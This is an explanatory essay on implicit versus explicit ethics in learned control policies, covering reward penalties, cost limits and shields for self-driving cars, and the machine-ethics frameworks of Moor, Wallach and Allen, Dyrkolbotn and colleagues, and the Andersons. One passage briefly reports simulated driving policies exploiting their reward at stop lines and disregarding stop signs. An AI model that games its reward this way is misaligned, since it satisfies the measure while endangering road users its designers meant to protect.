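# Implicit versus explicit ethics in learned control policies

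## What is a learned control policy, and where can ethics enter it?

A control policy is the part of an automated system that chooses what the system does next. In a self-driving car, it takes in the car's speed, the shape of the road and the positions of other road users, and outputs a steering angle and an acceleration. In a language-model agent (a text-generating model that can run commands and use software), it takes in an instruction and the record of the work so far, and outputs the next message or command. A policy is learned when an algorithm produces this mapping from observation to action, instead of an engineer writing it by hand. The algorithm adjusts the parameters of a neural network, often millions of them, until the network's choices score well on some measure.

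A programmer can add a line to a hand-written controller that makes a car give cyclists room, and anyone can check that line later. A trained network has no such line, so if a car controlled by one gives cyclists room, either something in the training produced the habit or somebody added a separate check on top of the network. Should designers write down ethical principles that the system must apply, or should they train the system to be safe and leave ethical behaviour to emerge? In machine ethics, an implicit ethical agent is a machine that behaves well only because of how people built it, while an explicit ethical agent represents ethical principles and uses them to make decisions.

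### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the standard way to produce a policy by trial and error. At each step, the policy receives an observation and picks an action. The environment, usually a simulator, then advances one step and returns a number called the reward. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compares this to a child learning to ride a bicycle, who is never told the correct handlebar angle and improves by falling and adjusting.

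The network starts with roughly random parameters and drives badly. The algorithm records what the policy did and what reward followed, then adjusts the parameters to make actions more likely if their results were better than expected and less likely if they were worse. It then collects new experience with the updated policy and repeats the process. Some choices have to be random, because otherwise the algorithm would never test actions that the current policy avoids. Training takes a lot of practice. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained each of their driving agents for 1.5 million timesteps on 1,300 recorded traffic scenes, and one training run in *Argus* (2026), which transfers a simulator-trained driving policy to real camera images, took 342 million steps.

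The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here π is the policy, rₜ is the reward at step t, and E is the average over all possible random outcomes. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 7.29. The goal is to find the policy that collects the most discounted reward on average over the long run.

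The designers have to express everything they want in a single number, the reward. Li and Okhrin gave 25 points for reaching the destination, plus small amounts for progress and for keeping to a desired speed. They deducted 15 for leaving the road, 10 for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The reward in *Argus* deducts 3 points for leaving the road and 0.5 for being rear-ended. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists collision penalties among the most frequently used reward terms, along with speed control and distance from the lane centre.

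The algorithm increases the reward, whatever the designers meant by it. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports mixed results for policies trained in simulated traffic without human driving data. They almost always turned from the correct lane in the test scenarios, and they drove through intersections without collisions. But they also exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, disregarded stop signs and relied too heavily on other cars to cooperate.

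### Limits on cost

A designer can also keep harm out of the reward and count it separately. The environment then returns two numbers at each step, a reward r and a cost c, and training must hold the expected total cost below a bound b, however much reward that sacrifices:

$$\max_{\pi}\; R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le b$$

Here R(π) is the expected discounted reward from the first formula, and C(π) is the same quantity with cost in place of reward at each step. The cost limit b must be on the same scale as the total it bounds, as *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) points out. A limit on a whole drive, unlike a limit on each manoeuvre, would let a car incur all of its permitted cost in one bad overtake.

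### A car behind a cyclist

Suppose a car is stuck behind a cyclist, with traffic coming the other way. (All the numbers here are invented.) Overtaking now saves 8 seconds but carries a 2% chance of a collision. The reward is one point per second saved, and staying behind the cyclist scores zero.

With a collision penalty of 100, overtaking is worth 8 − 0.02 × 100 = 6 points, so a well-trained policy overtakes. With a penalty of 500, it is worth 8 − 10 = −2 points, so the car waits. The decision changes at a penalty of 400, where the expected penalty cancels the 8 points.

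The collision penalty determines how much crash risk the car will accept to save time. With a penalty of 500, it accepts a collision risk of up to 1.6% to save 8 seconds and up to 4% to save 20. Those tradeoffs may or may not be sensible, but whoever set the penalty chose them, perhaps without calculating them. Bista warns that a collision penalty of 100 doesn't guarantee that the policy will avoid crashes, because it may still crash if it can gain enough reward elsewhere.

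*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) calculates the indifference point of published reward functions, which is the crash rate at which driving scores the same as leaving the car parked. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave a higher total to a drive that crashes halfway than to not setting out at all. None of the nine required safer driving than the paper's rough estimate for a drunk American 16- or 17-year-old, though one came from a racing video game, where real-world standards hardly apply. Designers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties low, because the policy crashes constantly early in training and a heavy penalty can teach it to stand still forever. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

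A limit could replace the penalty, so that no manoeuvre may carry more than a 1% chance of a collision. Overtaking carries a 2% chance, so it is not allowed, whether it would save 8 seconds or 800.

The words "no manoeuvre" matter because the standard formula limits only the average risk, so a single manoeuvre can exceed the limit. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) notes that such limits traditionally produce randomised policies, and gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. In the cyclist case, a car that overtook on a coin toss would have an average collision probability of 1% per encounter. It would satisfy the averaged limit and collect an average of 4 points per encounter, but it would expose about half the cyclists to a 2% risk of collision.

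Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prefer limits for requirements that nobody may trade away, partly for accountability. An outsider can check whether a policy meets a limit of 1%. If an engineer loosens the limit to 3%, the change is obvious, whereas cutting a penalty from 500 to 300 has a similar effect but passes for routine tuning. They also concede that a limit met on the training data may fail on new data. This matters on the road because the limit constrains the network only during training, not while it drives.

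While the car is driving, a shield filters the policy's actions before they reach the controls, blocking or replacing any that break a stated rule. Suppose the rule requires a side gap of 1.5 m when passing a cyclist, and oncoming cars leave 4 m of free road. The cyclist takes up the first metre and the car is 1.9 m wide, so passing with the required gap takes 4.4 m. The shield blocks the pass and the car stays behind the cyclist, even if the underlying network was trained with a penalty of 100 and would have passed.

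### Three designs

The penalties of 100 and 500 and the 1% limit in the example so far treat all collisions the same. This kind of training is safety-only, meaning that it penalises or limits accidents but states no principle about whose risk counts or how to share it. In practice, the line between safety and ethics is a little blurred. Li and Okhrin deducted 15 points for hitting a cyclist and 10 for hitting a car, even for the agent they call standard, which is already a small judgement about who needs protection.

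In the second design, designers write an ethical principle into the reward or the cost during training. Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. Put harm on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that the collision would do 0.9 to the cyclist and 0.05 to the people in the car. At a 2% chance, the cyclist's risk is 0.018 and the occupants' is 0.001. Now charge the policy 500 points per unit of risk. If the charge counts only the occupants, overtaking costs 0.5 points, is worth 7.5, and the car goes. If it counts everyone, overtaking costs 9.5, is worth −1.5, and the car waits. The road, the crash probability and the weight are the same in both cases, and the decision turns entirely on who is in the sum. (Whose risk to count is a separate choice from whether to use a penalty or a limit. Designers can put a limit on everyone's risk just as well as a price.)

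Li and Okhrin built agents along these lines, penalizing some for risk to their own car alone and others for risk to all road users. One of their test scenes resembles the invented one, with a cyclist on a two-way road and dense traffic in the opposite lane. The standard agent tried to overtake with an uncomfortably small gap, while the full ethical agent stayed behind at a distance. But two stripped-down versions of the ethical agent also tried to overtake. Putting a principle into the training objective does not ensure that the policy learns it, and the trained policy selects actions without evaluating the principle.

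The third design is a run-time ethical procedure, a principle that the system applies to its options when it acts. The shield with the 1.5 m rule, which singles out cyclists for protection, is about the simplest example. A car with a more elaborate procedure might estimate the risk that each available manoeuvre poses to each person, then choose a manoeuvre by a stated principle. A language-model agent might compare its plan with a written ethical code before it runs a command. Such a procedure can be added to any trained policy, but it does not necessarily improve the policy itself. Bista notes that when engineers add a filter only after training, the policy may never learn to propose safe actions on its own.

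Researchers have mostly worked on adding ethics during training. The review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) lists 22 works that change the reward function and 8 that change the policy, often by having it learn from an expert's demonstrations.

### Why one design's results do not carry over to another

All three designs can produce the same sensible behaviour in the original scene, but differences appear when the scene changes. In the second row of the table, overtaking would save 20 seconds. In the third, a slow delivery cart with nobody aboard replaces the cyclist. The chance of a collision is still 2%, and the harm to the car's occupants is still 0.05.

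| Scene | Safety-only training (penalty of 500 per collision) | Ethical objective (500 points per unit of everyone's risk) | Shield for cyclists, over a policy trained with a penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist, 8 seconds saved | Waits (−2) | Waits (−1.5) | Waits (gap too small) |
| Cyclist, 20 seconds saved | Overtakes (+10) | Overtakes (+10.5) | Waits (gap too small) |
| Empty cart, 8 seconds saved | Waits (−2) | Overtakes (+7.5) | Overtakes (+6; rule does not apply) |

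An observer who saw only the first row would learn that the car waits behind cyclists, but not why. The reason matters because it determines what the car does in the next situation, which may be untested.

The designs also fail in different ways. A collision penalty fails when the weight it gives collisions relative to other goals doesn't suit the case, as in the second row. An ethical objective has the same weakness if it can be traded off against other goals, and the network may also learn the principle badly. A shield can enforce its rule perfectly and still do harm if the rule is poor or the sensors misjudge the gap. More training might fix a badly learned principle, but it would not fix a bad rule in a shield.

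Published comparisons often do not show whether an ethical agent does better because of its ethical principle or because it is more cautious, which a larger collision penalty could also have achieved. Vishwanath and colleagues found that researchers generally tested their ethical agents against baselines that did not represent ethics, and seldom against a rival ethical approach. A fair test of an ethical objective needs a comparison with an equally cautious agent whose objective covers only safety. For a run-time procedure, the natural comparison is the same policy with the procedure switched off.

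## When is a machine's ethics implicit, and when explicit?

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, introduced the terms implicit and explicit ethical agent for the middle two levels of a four-level scale. The lowest level is the ethical-impact agent, a machine whose actions help or harm people, whether or not anyone intended them to. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, gives the example of a computerised watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Another example is the robotic camel jockey in Qatar, which reduced the need for slave boys to ride the camels.

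Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually about safety or security. Warning devices in a plane alert the pilots when the ground is near or another plane is on a collision course. A cash machine pays out the right amount, checks that the money is available and often limits daily withdrawals. Moor describes these as designed reflexes.

An explicit ethical agent can identify ethically relevant information in various situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Moor considered such machines futuristic and took his example from Isaac Asimov's stories, where robots check three laws before they act. The robots must not harm humans or let them come to harm, must obey orders, and must protect themselves, with the earlier laws taking priority. The highest grade, the full ethical agent, also has consciousness, free will and intentionality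 (roughly, thoughts that are about something). Moor's main example is a normal adult human.

A machine can be on this scale and still behave badly. When a virus makes a computer send spam, Moor calls the computer an implicit unethical agent, with a built-in vice.

Moor wrote that the difference between implicit and explicit ethical agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree, and that an explicit agent need only act as if it had general principles that it adjusts to the situation. He also thought that a machine might acquire ethical insight through neural network training, as well as from a long hand-written program, so a machine is not implicit just because it learned its ethics. The "as if" condition is more problematic, because a network might behave in a principled way without containing anything that resembles a principle.

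Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, draw the distinction more strictly. They call a system explicitly ethical if it considers questions of right and wrong as part of making its decision. They call it implicitly ethical if its ethical decisions result from its specification and design, and it never considers which course of action is correct.

### Wallach and Allen's two schemes

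Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, and the philosopher Colin Allen set out two further schemes in their book *Moral Machines*. One has three levels: operational morality, functional morality and full moral agency. Wallach explains in *The Conscience Of The Machine* that a machine is operationally moral to the extent that its designers can predict the situations it will meet and build in the right responses. Once they can no longer predict how it will behave with new inputs, it needs functional morality, which means it must process moral considerations itself when it selects an action. Human beings have full moral agency.

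"Functional" does not mean the same as "explicit", as an autopilot shows. It flies with a lot of independence but little sensitivity to ethical values. In Wallach and Allen's scheme, it has some functional morality because of that independence, while in Moor's it is an implicit agent. Even specialists mix up these terms. In a talk at a conference on moral AI, Wallach used the camel jockeys as an example of Moor's implicit agents, although Moor had put them one grade lower.

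The other scheme classifies designs as top-down, bottom-up or hybrid. In a top-down design, the engineers start from a stated rule or theory, such as the Ten Commandments or the utilitarian maxim, and must decide how strictly the machine has to follow it. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) distinguishes hard constraints, which the machine must never violate, from soft ones, which it may stretch in pursuit of other goals. The paper compares this to the difference between absolute duties and prima facie duties, which a stronger duty can override. In reinforcement learning, designers face much the same decision when they choose between a cost limit and a penalty.

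In a bottom-up design, the machine learns its ethics, for instance through reinforcement learning that rewards praiseworthy actions. In an early proposal, the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested that machines might align themselves with human values by observing human behaviour, and Wallach counts this as bottom-up too.

Hybrid approaches combine the two. Wallach and Allen give virtue ethics as an example, because designers can describe honesty or courage in advance, but people acquire these traits through practice. Dennis and Fisher mention a more mechanical kind, in which the machine learns how good or bad various outcomes are and then applies a stated theory to those values.

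### Where the principle comes from, and whether the machine uses it

Wallach writes in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* that bottom-up approaches do not define rules explicitly and that the system learns about them through experience. This description conflates where a principle comes from with whether the machine represents it when making decisions. A machine can learn a principle from examples and then apply it as a written rule, and designers can use a written principle to train a machine that never represents it.

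| | Machine acts without consulting an ethical principle | Machine consults an ethical principle when it acts |
|---|---|---|
| **Designers stated the principle** | Cash machine; driving policy trained on everyone's risk | Robot that ranks its options by Asimov's laws; 1.5 m shield for cyclists (borderline) |
| **Machine learned from cases or examples** | Neural network trained on judged cases of killing and letting die | Medical adviser that learned a rule from judged cases |

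The driving policy is in the top row because its designers decided whose risk to count. Wallach might call it bottom-up, since it learned its behaviour from rewards and costs, though "hybrid" would also be fair. It belongs more clearly in the left-hand column, because it doesn't use the cost formula once training ends.

The shield is harder to classify as implicit or explicit. It checks a written rule before every pass, but the rule specifies only a distance, not the engineers' reason for choosing it. A cash machine similarly enforces a withdrawal limit without containing the bank's reason for it. Moor's remark about degrees fits this case well.

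Dennis and Fisher describe a robot that works near a person in a space with safe and dangerous objects. If the person seems to be heading for danger, a planning program suggests points where the robot could intercept the person, and a separate program ranks these suggestions by Asimov's laws. Because the ranking is explicit, Dennis and Fisher could check it exhaustively for cases with two or three available tasks. They found that whenever the program chose a task that violated the third law, every alternative violated the first or second.

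A machine in the right-hand column can still choose badly. Another of their examples is a smart home programmed with the principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology and forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The programmers gave "lights on" a value of −1, because lighting uses up resources, and "people are safe" a value of +10. In the scenario, a fire broke out in the dark and the residents needed light to get out. The program ruled out the evacuation because turning on the lights would have been a bad effect used as the means to a good one.

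Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built the medical adviser, MedEthEx. It deals with one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient refuses a treatment that a health-care worker has recommended, and the worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties bear on the choice: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good. Each option gets a score on each duty, from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (fully satisfied).

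On these scales, there are 18 possible cases in which one option is better than the other. The Andersons gave the program four of them with the right answers, and the same four in reverse as examples of wrong answers. The program started from the hypothesis that every action is preferable to every other, then added and refined conditions until the hypothesis fitted all the examples. In words, the resulting principle was to challenge the patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve any violation of the duty to avoid harm or a severe violation of the duty to do good. The principle gave the correct answer in the other 14 cases.

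Suppose fear is impairing the patient's judgement, and accepting the refusal would score −2 on doing good because the treatment would help a great deal. MedEthEx subtracts one option's scores from the other's, checks the differences against its principle and advises the worker to try again. It can also display the principle to justify its advice. The Andersons reused the principle in EthEl, an elder-care system that decides when to remind a patient to take medication and when to notify an overseer that the patient has refused.

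MedEthEx is a small system, and the Andersons assumed that bioethicists agreed on the correct answers. But it shows that a machine can learn a principle from cases and still be explicit, as Moor had allowed. The neural network in the table, by the philosopher Marcello Guarini, also learned from judged cases and produced plausible verdicts on new ones, but it could not produce a principle to support them.

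### A definition for outside observers

Applying Moor's scale requires knowing what goes on inside the machine. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, think this makes the scale useless for regulation, because artificial agents are often too complex and opaque for anyone to inspect their reasoning. They also object that Moor never explains what "ethical" means. They take it to mean meeting a concrete set of expectations about behaviour, whatever moral theory might justify those expectations.

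They keep one idea that they attribute to Moor, which is that a machine meets an expectation implicitly if it lacks the ability to violate it. For a machine to be explicitly ethical in a given choice, they require two conditions:

- **Condition I.** Observers have a theory of which options count as ethical, and this theory partly predicts what the machine does, better than any other known theory.
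- **Condition II.** Nobody can guarantee that the machine will always choose one of the options that the theory counts as ethical.

A learning system fails Condition I if its behaviour fits no ethical theory. A machine fails Condition II if someone can guarantee that it will behave well, so such a machine is implicitly ethical no matter how sophisticated its reasoning is.

Their example is a robotic floor cleaner in a house with stairs and a toddler. If the manufacturer cannot guarantee that the robot will never push the toddler down the stairs, it could label the robot as implicitly ethical and require supervision, or it could build a robot that predicts the consequences of its actions and takes them into account. If the best theory of that second robot's behaviour counts pushing toddlers as unethical, the robot is explicitly ethical, even though it might still push one. But if someone lists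 every situation the robot could face and proves that it never pushes a toddler in any of them, the robot becomes implicitly ethical again.

The formal version uses the set A of available actions and three of its subsets. The subset G_β contains the actions permitted by outside expectations, and G_α contains those permitted from the machine's own perspective (in practice, its developer's). C contains the actions that would count as a malfunction, because the manufacturer promised the machine would not perform them. The notation x ∼_β y means that x and y are ethically equivalent by outside expectations, and x ∼_α y means the same from the machine's perspective. Any action equivalent to a permitted one by outside expectations is also permitted, and no permitted action is a malfunction.

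A machine is implicitly ethical if

$$G_\alpha \subseteq G_\beta, \qquad A \setminus G_\alpha = C, \qquad x \sim_\beta y \ \text{ for all } x, y \in G_\alpha$$

In words, everything the machine permits is really permitted, everything else would be a defect, and the permitted options are all ethically equivalent, so the machine has no ethical choice left to make. It is explicitly ethical if

$$x \in G_\alpha,\ x \sim_\beta y \ \Rightarrow\ y \in G_\alpha$$

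$$x \in G_\beta,\ x \sim_\alpha y \ \Rightarrow\ y \in G_\beta$$

$$(A \setminus G_\beta) \setminus C \neq \emptyset$$

The first two lines require the machine to group actions in a way that respects the real ethical differences. The third requires at least one wrong action that would not count as a defect. No machine can meet both definitions, because in an implicitly ethical machine every action outside C is permitted, so none of those actions is wrong.

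Suppose the floor cleaner now has three options when the toddler is in its way: wait, go around or push past. Waiting and going around are equally acceptable, and the robot sorts all three options correctly. If the manufacturer promises that the robot will never push past, C contains that action and the robot is implicitly ethical. If the manufacturer makes no such promise, C is empty and the robot is explicitly ethical. The software could be identical in both cases. This is an odd result if the definition is meant to describe what kind of agent a machine is, but it makes more sense if the purpose is to assign liability.

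### Defective product or careless decision?

Dyrkolbotn and colleagues mainly care about liability. When an implicitly ethical machine does wrong, they consider it defective, like a toaster that electrocutes someone, which has malfunctioned rather than attempted murder. Ordinary product liability rules can handle such cases, and the blame falls on people, such as the developers.

If an explicitly ethical machine does wrong, a court could no longer conclude that it was defective, since nobody had guaranteed its behaviour. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues think the law would need something closer to a standard of due care, applied to the machine's own conduct. For example, a floor cleaner that pushed a toddler would fall short of that standard unless there was a good excuse for the push. Blame might fall on the company that supplied the ethical reasoning component, or on the machine itself as a stand-in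 for several stakeholders. Testers could also no longer certify that the machine never does certain things, only that it always takes certain considerations into account.

One worry about this proposal is that manufacturers would have a reason to promise less, since a wrong action counts as a defect only when they promised to prevent it. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues are more worried about the opposite policy, strict liability, under which the injured party would not have to show fault. They expect it to discourage work on explicitly ethical machines and to shield the technology from close scrutiny after an accident.

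### A machine that maximises a table of utilities

The definitions conflict most over a simple machine that receives a table of numbers for the possible outcomes and picks the action with the highest total. The Andersons describe such a procedure for act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences for everyone affected. For each person, the machine multiplies the intensity of pleasure or displeasure (from −2 to 2) by its duration and probability, then adds up the results.

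Suppose a care robot is choosing an outing for two residents. For each resident, it multiplies the intensity of pleasure (negative for displeasure) by its duration in days and its probability, then adds the two results. In this invented example, a concert has a 90% chance of delighting one resident for a day and is certain to bore the other for a day, so it scores 2 × 1 × 0.9 − 1 × 1 × 1 = 0.8. A walk is certain to please both mildly for half a day, so it scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the robot chooses it.

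The Andersons call an agent explicit if it calculates the best action using an ethical principle and can cite that principle in its defence. The care robot makes this calculation and could easily cite its principle, so they would call it explicit. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues call such a machine implicit. They point out that a calculator also maximises something, correct arithmetic, and nobody thinks it is an ethical reasoner. They would sooner apply that term to a person who tries to apply utilitarianism and always gets the sums wrong, because that person is at least reasoning independently about what to do.

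They extend this verdict to a machine that works out the numbers itself, provided it does so without autonomy. But they also treat unpredictability as evidence of autonomy, which makes the verdict hard to maintain outside a toy example. A robot that estimates pleasure from camera images of faces will misjudge some of them. Nobody could guarantee that it would choose the ethical option, so it would meet Condition II. If utilitarianism predicted its choices better than any other theory, it would also meet Condition I. Whether the same maximising rule counted as implicit or explicit would then depend on whether the robot read the numbers from a fixed table or estimated them from camera images.

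Researchers have placed one real system on both sides of this dispute. In 2016, Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and a colleague published a controller for uncrewed aircraft that ranks ethical principles by how bad it would be to violate them. Dennis and Fisher include it in their discussion of explicitly ethical systems. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues cite it as an implicit one, even though Slavkovik co-wrote both their paper and the 2016 one.

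The two camps also disagree about what an explanation proves. Moor thought the most convincing way to assess a robot's ethical competence would be to examine its justifications. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues object that different ethical theories often recommend the same action, so a machine can give a respectable reason that had nothing to do with its choice. Their objection seems right to me as a point about evidence, but it applies less to MedEthEx, which displays the principle that produced its answer.

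### A driving policy trained with an ethical cost

Li and Okhrin's full ethical agent, which trained on the risk to all road users, can be classed as explicit or implicit, depending on the definition. Its makers could reasonably call its ethics explicit, since the principle is written in the training code for anyone to read. But the ethical considerations were built in at the design stage, as with the cash machine, and the finished network never refers to them. The policy is therefore an implicit ethical agent under Moor's scheme, and more clearly so under Dennis and Fisher's version of it.

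Moor's "as if" is open to interpretation. If the policy adjusted sensibly to scenes unlike any in its training, waiting behind a cyclist but passing an empty cart, it would be acting as if it had a general principle. Designers could also deliberately make the policy's ethics explicit. Many methods for training with a cost limit train a second network, called a critic, to predict how much cost an action will lead to. Designers usually leave the critic out of the finished car. If they kept it, and had the car compare the predicted risk to everyone from each possible manoeuvre before choosing one, the car would have a run-time ethical procedure.

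Under the observer's definition, Condition II is easy to meet, because nobody can guarantee what a large network will do in traffic. Condition I has to be tested by experiment, by comparing the car with an equally cautious safety-only agent. The theory that the car limits everyone's risk must predict its driving better than the simpler theory that it is cautious. If both theories predict the driving equally well, the car does not qualify, regardless of what its designers put in the cost function. A policy trained only for safety could also qualify if an ethical theory happened to predict its behaviour best.

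In their formal version, which they call preliminary, Dyrkolbotn and colleagues assume that if observers cannot work out how a machine sorts its options, the machine groups actions exactly as outside expectations do and permits none of them. Taken literally, this assumption automatically satisfies the first two requirements for explicit agency. An opaque network would then count as explicitly ethical whenever some wrong action was not a defect, even though it would fail Condition I.

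If the car hits a cyclist, the choice of definition could affect the legal case. Moor's classification and the liability argument together make the crash evidence of a defective product. A manufacturer that preferred a due-care standard might point to the ethical formula in its training code, but under Condition I the manufacturer would have to show that the principle predicts how the car drives.

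## What speaks for and against writing ethics down as a decision procedure?

A manufacturer could show that more easily if its car checked every manoeuvre against a written principle and recorded the result. The Andersons want explicit ethical agents largely for this kind of accountability. They think a machine with correct judgements but no principle to appeal to lacks something essential. They compare it to a person who, in Kant's terms, acts in accordance with duty but not from a sense of duty.

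### The case for written principles

People will question what machines do to them, and the Andersons expect that only an appeal to an acceptable principle will satisfy them. MedEthEx can cite the principle that produced its answer, but not every explicit machine can. The roboticist Alan Winfield considers one of his own robots explicit on Moor's scale because it predicts the results of its actions and applies a rule to them. Yet he concedes in *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015) that the robot cannot justify its decisions afterwards. Better record-keeping would do much to fix this. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) describes a simulated care robot that logs which rules each option would break and which past cases influenced its decision.

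The listener also has to accept the principle. The Andersons picked medical ethics partly because experts agree more there than in other fields. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), they recommend keeping humans in the loop where people disagree about the ethics, which would exclude many hard cases.

They next argue that a principle lets a machine work out cases nobody foresaw, whereas ad hoc programming covers only those the programmer thought of. Their evidence is EthEl, their elder-care system, which uses a principle that MedEthEx learned from a different dilemma. A doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do and how many hours the harm would take to occur, then does the same for the lost benefit. As the hours pass, the program raises its scores for reminding the patient or notifying the overseer, and it acts once the principle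 favours acting.

The principle did carry over from one dilemma to the other, but this relied heavily on people. The Andersons noticed that both dilemmas involved the same three duties, and a doctor supplies the scores for each duty. A car that meets a loose horse on the road has nobody to identify the duties at stake or tell it how to score them.

The Andersons also want principles that people can inspect. Inspection works only if readers can see what a principle implies. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that would not turn on the lights to evacuate people from a fire. Its designers wrote the model themselves, in a few readable lines, and still missed this consequence. At first they could not agree on a remedy. They now lean towards changing the description of the facts rather than the ethical principle. They would treat the use of electricity as a later side effect of the lights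 being on, so that it no longer counts as a means to the evacuation.

### Proving a rule and testing a habit

Dennis and Fisher's stronger argument for writing norms down is that computer scientists already know how to check written programs. A model checker goes through every possible run of a program and tests whether a stated property always holds. They could exhaustively check the robot that ranks tasks by Asimov's laws because each law can relate two tasks in only three ways: the first is better, the second is better, or they tie.

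Nobody can list the possible inputs to a neural network that drives from camera images. For learned behaviour, Dennis and Fisher expect either probabilistic results that rest on strong assumptions, or ordinary testing. Testing gets expensive when failures are rare. Suppose a tester wants to be 95% confident that a trained car leaves a cyclist too little room in fewer than one pass in 10,000. If every test is independent and the car never fails, the number of tests N must satisfy

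$$(1 - 0.0001)^N \le 0.05$$

which takes about 30,000 passes. The test scenes also have to resemble the roads where the car will drive, and the formula cannot check that.

Proofs depend on assumptions too. Dennis and Fisher note that their check did not validate whether Asimov's ranking matched anyone's values. A proof about the 1.5 m shield would show only that the car never passes when the *measured* space is too small. The measurement would probably come from a trained vision system, which only testing can assess. The statistical problem would move from the driving to the vision system, which may still be progress because measuring a space is a narrower task than driving well.

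The same tools work on a rule that a machine learned, provided it is stored as a rule, as in MedEthEx. They can't check a policy whose designers put an ethical principle into the training objective, because the finished network contains no statement of that principle. The verification argument therefore supports run-time procedures but gives no reason to prefer an ethical objective over safety-only training. Yamakawa, Slavkovik and Rzepka (2026) call for using formal verification and emergent approaches together in their preface to a January 2026 workshop on machine ethics.

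### Can anyone write moral knowledge down?

All of this assumes that ethics can be written down. The philosopher John McDowell, drawing on Aristotle, argued that nobody can codify what a virtuous person knows. However carefully someone states the rules, applying them mechanically will seem plainly wrong in some cases, and good people recognise those cases without consulting another rule.

Jonathan Dancy went further, holding that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but perhaps not if they stole it from a library. The Andersons' scheme handles many exceptions by letting a stronger duty override a weaker one, but it doesn't meet Dancy's objection, because each duty still always counts in the same direction. Similarly, a driving cost function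 that adds 500 points per unit of risk always counts risk against an action.

If McDowell or Dancy is right, learning from cases looks like the natural alternative. Marcello Guarini's neural network was partly a test of that idea. Its verdicts on killing and letting die were plausible, but Guarini concluded that principles were also needed. When two verdicts seem inconsistent, someone has to find a morally relevant difference between the cases or change one of the verdicts, and people appear to use explicit rules to do this. A machine that cannot question its training cases is safe only if its designers chose those cases perfectly.

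Guarini's argument is about revising judgements, which need not happen inside the machine. Engineers could examine a network's verdicts, state the principle that some of them violate, and retrain it. His argument is therefore a good reason to keep written principles somewhere in the process, but a weaker reason for having a car apply them while driving.

On more practical grounds, Ramanayake and Nallur doubt that designers can complete a rule set for a setting as varied as elder care. They cite an estimate that adapting a driverless car's rule book to local ethics would take nearly 200 rules, ordered in several different ways. They also object to purely learned ethics, because it contains no account of what ethical behaviour is and so cannot ensure that the machine has learned it. Their care robot has two fixed rules, to obey the resident and to report a missed dose if the resident acknowledged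 the reminder. It may make an exception to a rule only if the stored judgements of an experienced care worker support the exception and it fits the robot's "character", a group of settings for how much the robot favours autonomy, wellbeing and risk.

*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (Passamonti, 2024) raises a mathematical objection to explicit machines that infer their principles from data. Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish. Passamonti concludes that nobody can guarantee that such a machine will always reach a moral decision. This does not seem to follow, because Turing's result covers all possible programs, and engineers can write one that always stops by having it score a fixed list of options and fall back on a default action when time runs out.

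### The right act and the right way to decide

Even someone who is sure which ethical principle is correct may have reason not to program a machine to apply it. In 1971, the philosopher R. Eugene Bales pointed out that utilitarianism can be a true account of what makes acts right without being a good method for choosing them. A driver who calculates expected harm when a child runs into the road will brake too late, so a reflex would be better by the utilitarian's own standard.

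Peter Railton gives the example of Juan, who makes an extra trip to see his wife because she seems depressed, although the money would do more good as a donation. The trip may be the wrong act by a consequentialist standard. But a man who could calmly stay at home might do less good over his whole life, so a consequentialist can want Juan to have the character he has. R. M. Hare similarly divided moral thinking into two levels. He thought people should mostly follow simple, thoroughly absorbed principles in everyday life, and save critical, utilitarian thinking for choosing those principles and resolving conflicts between them.

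This is probably the best philosophical argument for putting ethics only into training. The designers do the critical thinking when they set the cost function, and the network acquires the habits. A consequentialist would then ask whether a policy with good habits does less harm on the road than one that calculates, and only an experiment could answer that.

The obvious reply is that machines don't share the human weaknesses that make habits necessary. The Andersons note that people estimate where a machine would do the arithmetic, favour themselves and their friends, and overlook some of their options. Hare himself imagined an archangel with superhuman powers of thought and no bias, who could do critical thinking all the time. A car's computer resembles the archangel in arithmetic but not in knowledge. If it puts the chance of a collision at 2% when the true figure is 6%, calculating faster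 won't help. (Training in an inaccurate simulator would instil the same mistake.)

Relying on habits also makes individual actions harder to justify. Juan's character sometimes leads him to do the wrong thing, and designers who train for the best habits must accept in advance that their systems will sometimes do the same. The manufacturer could tell an injured cyclist only that the car's habits do the least harm overall, whereas the Andersons wanted a justification for each case.

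### Winfield's robots and the hole

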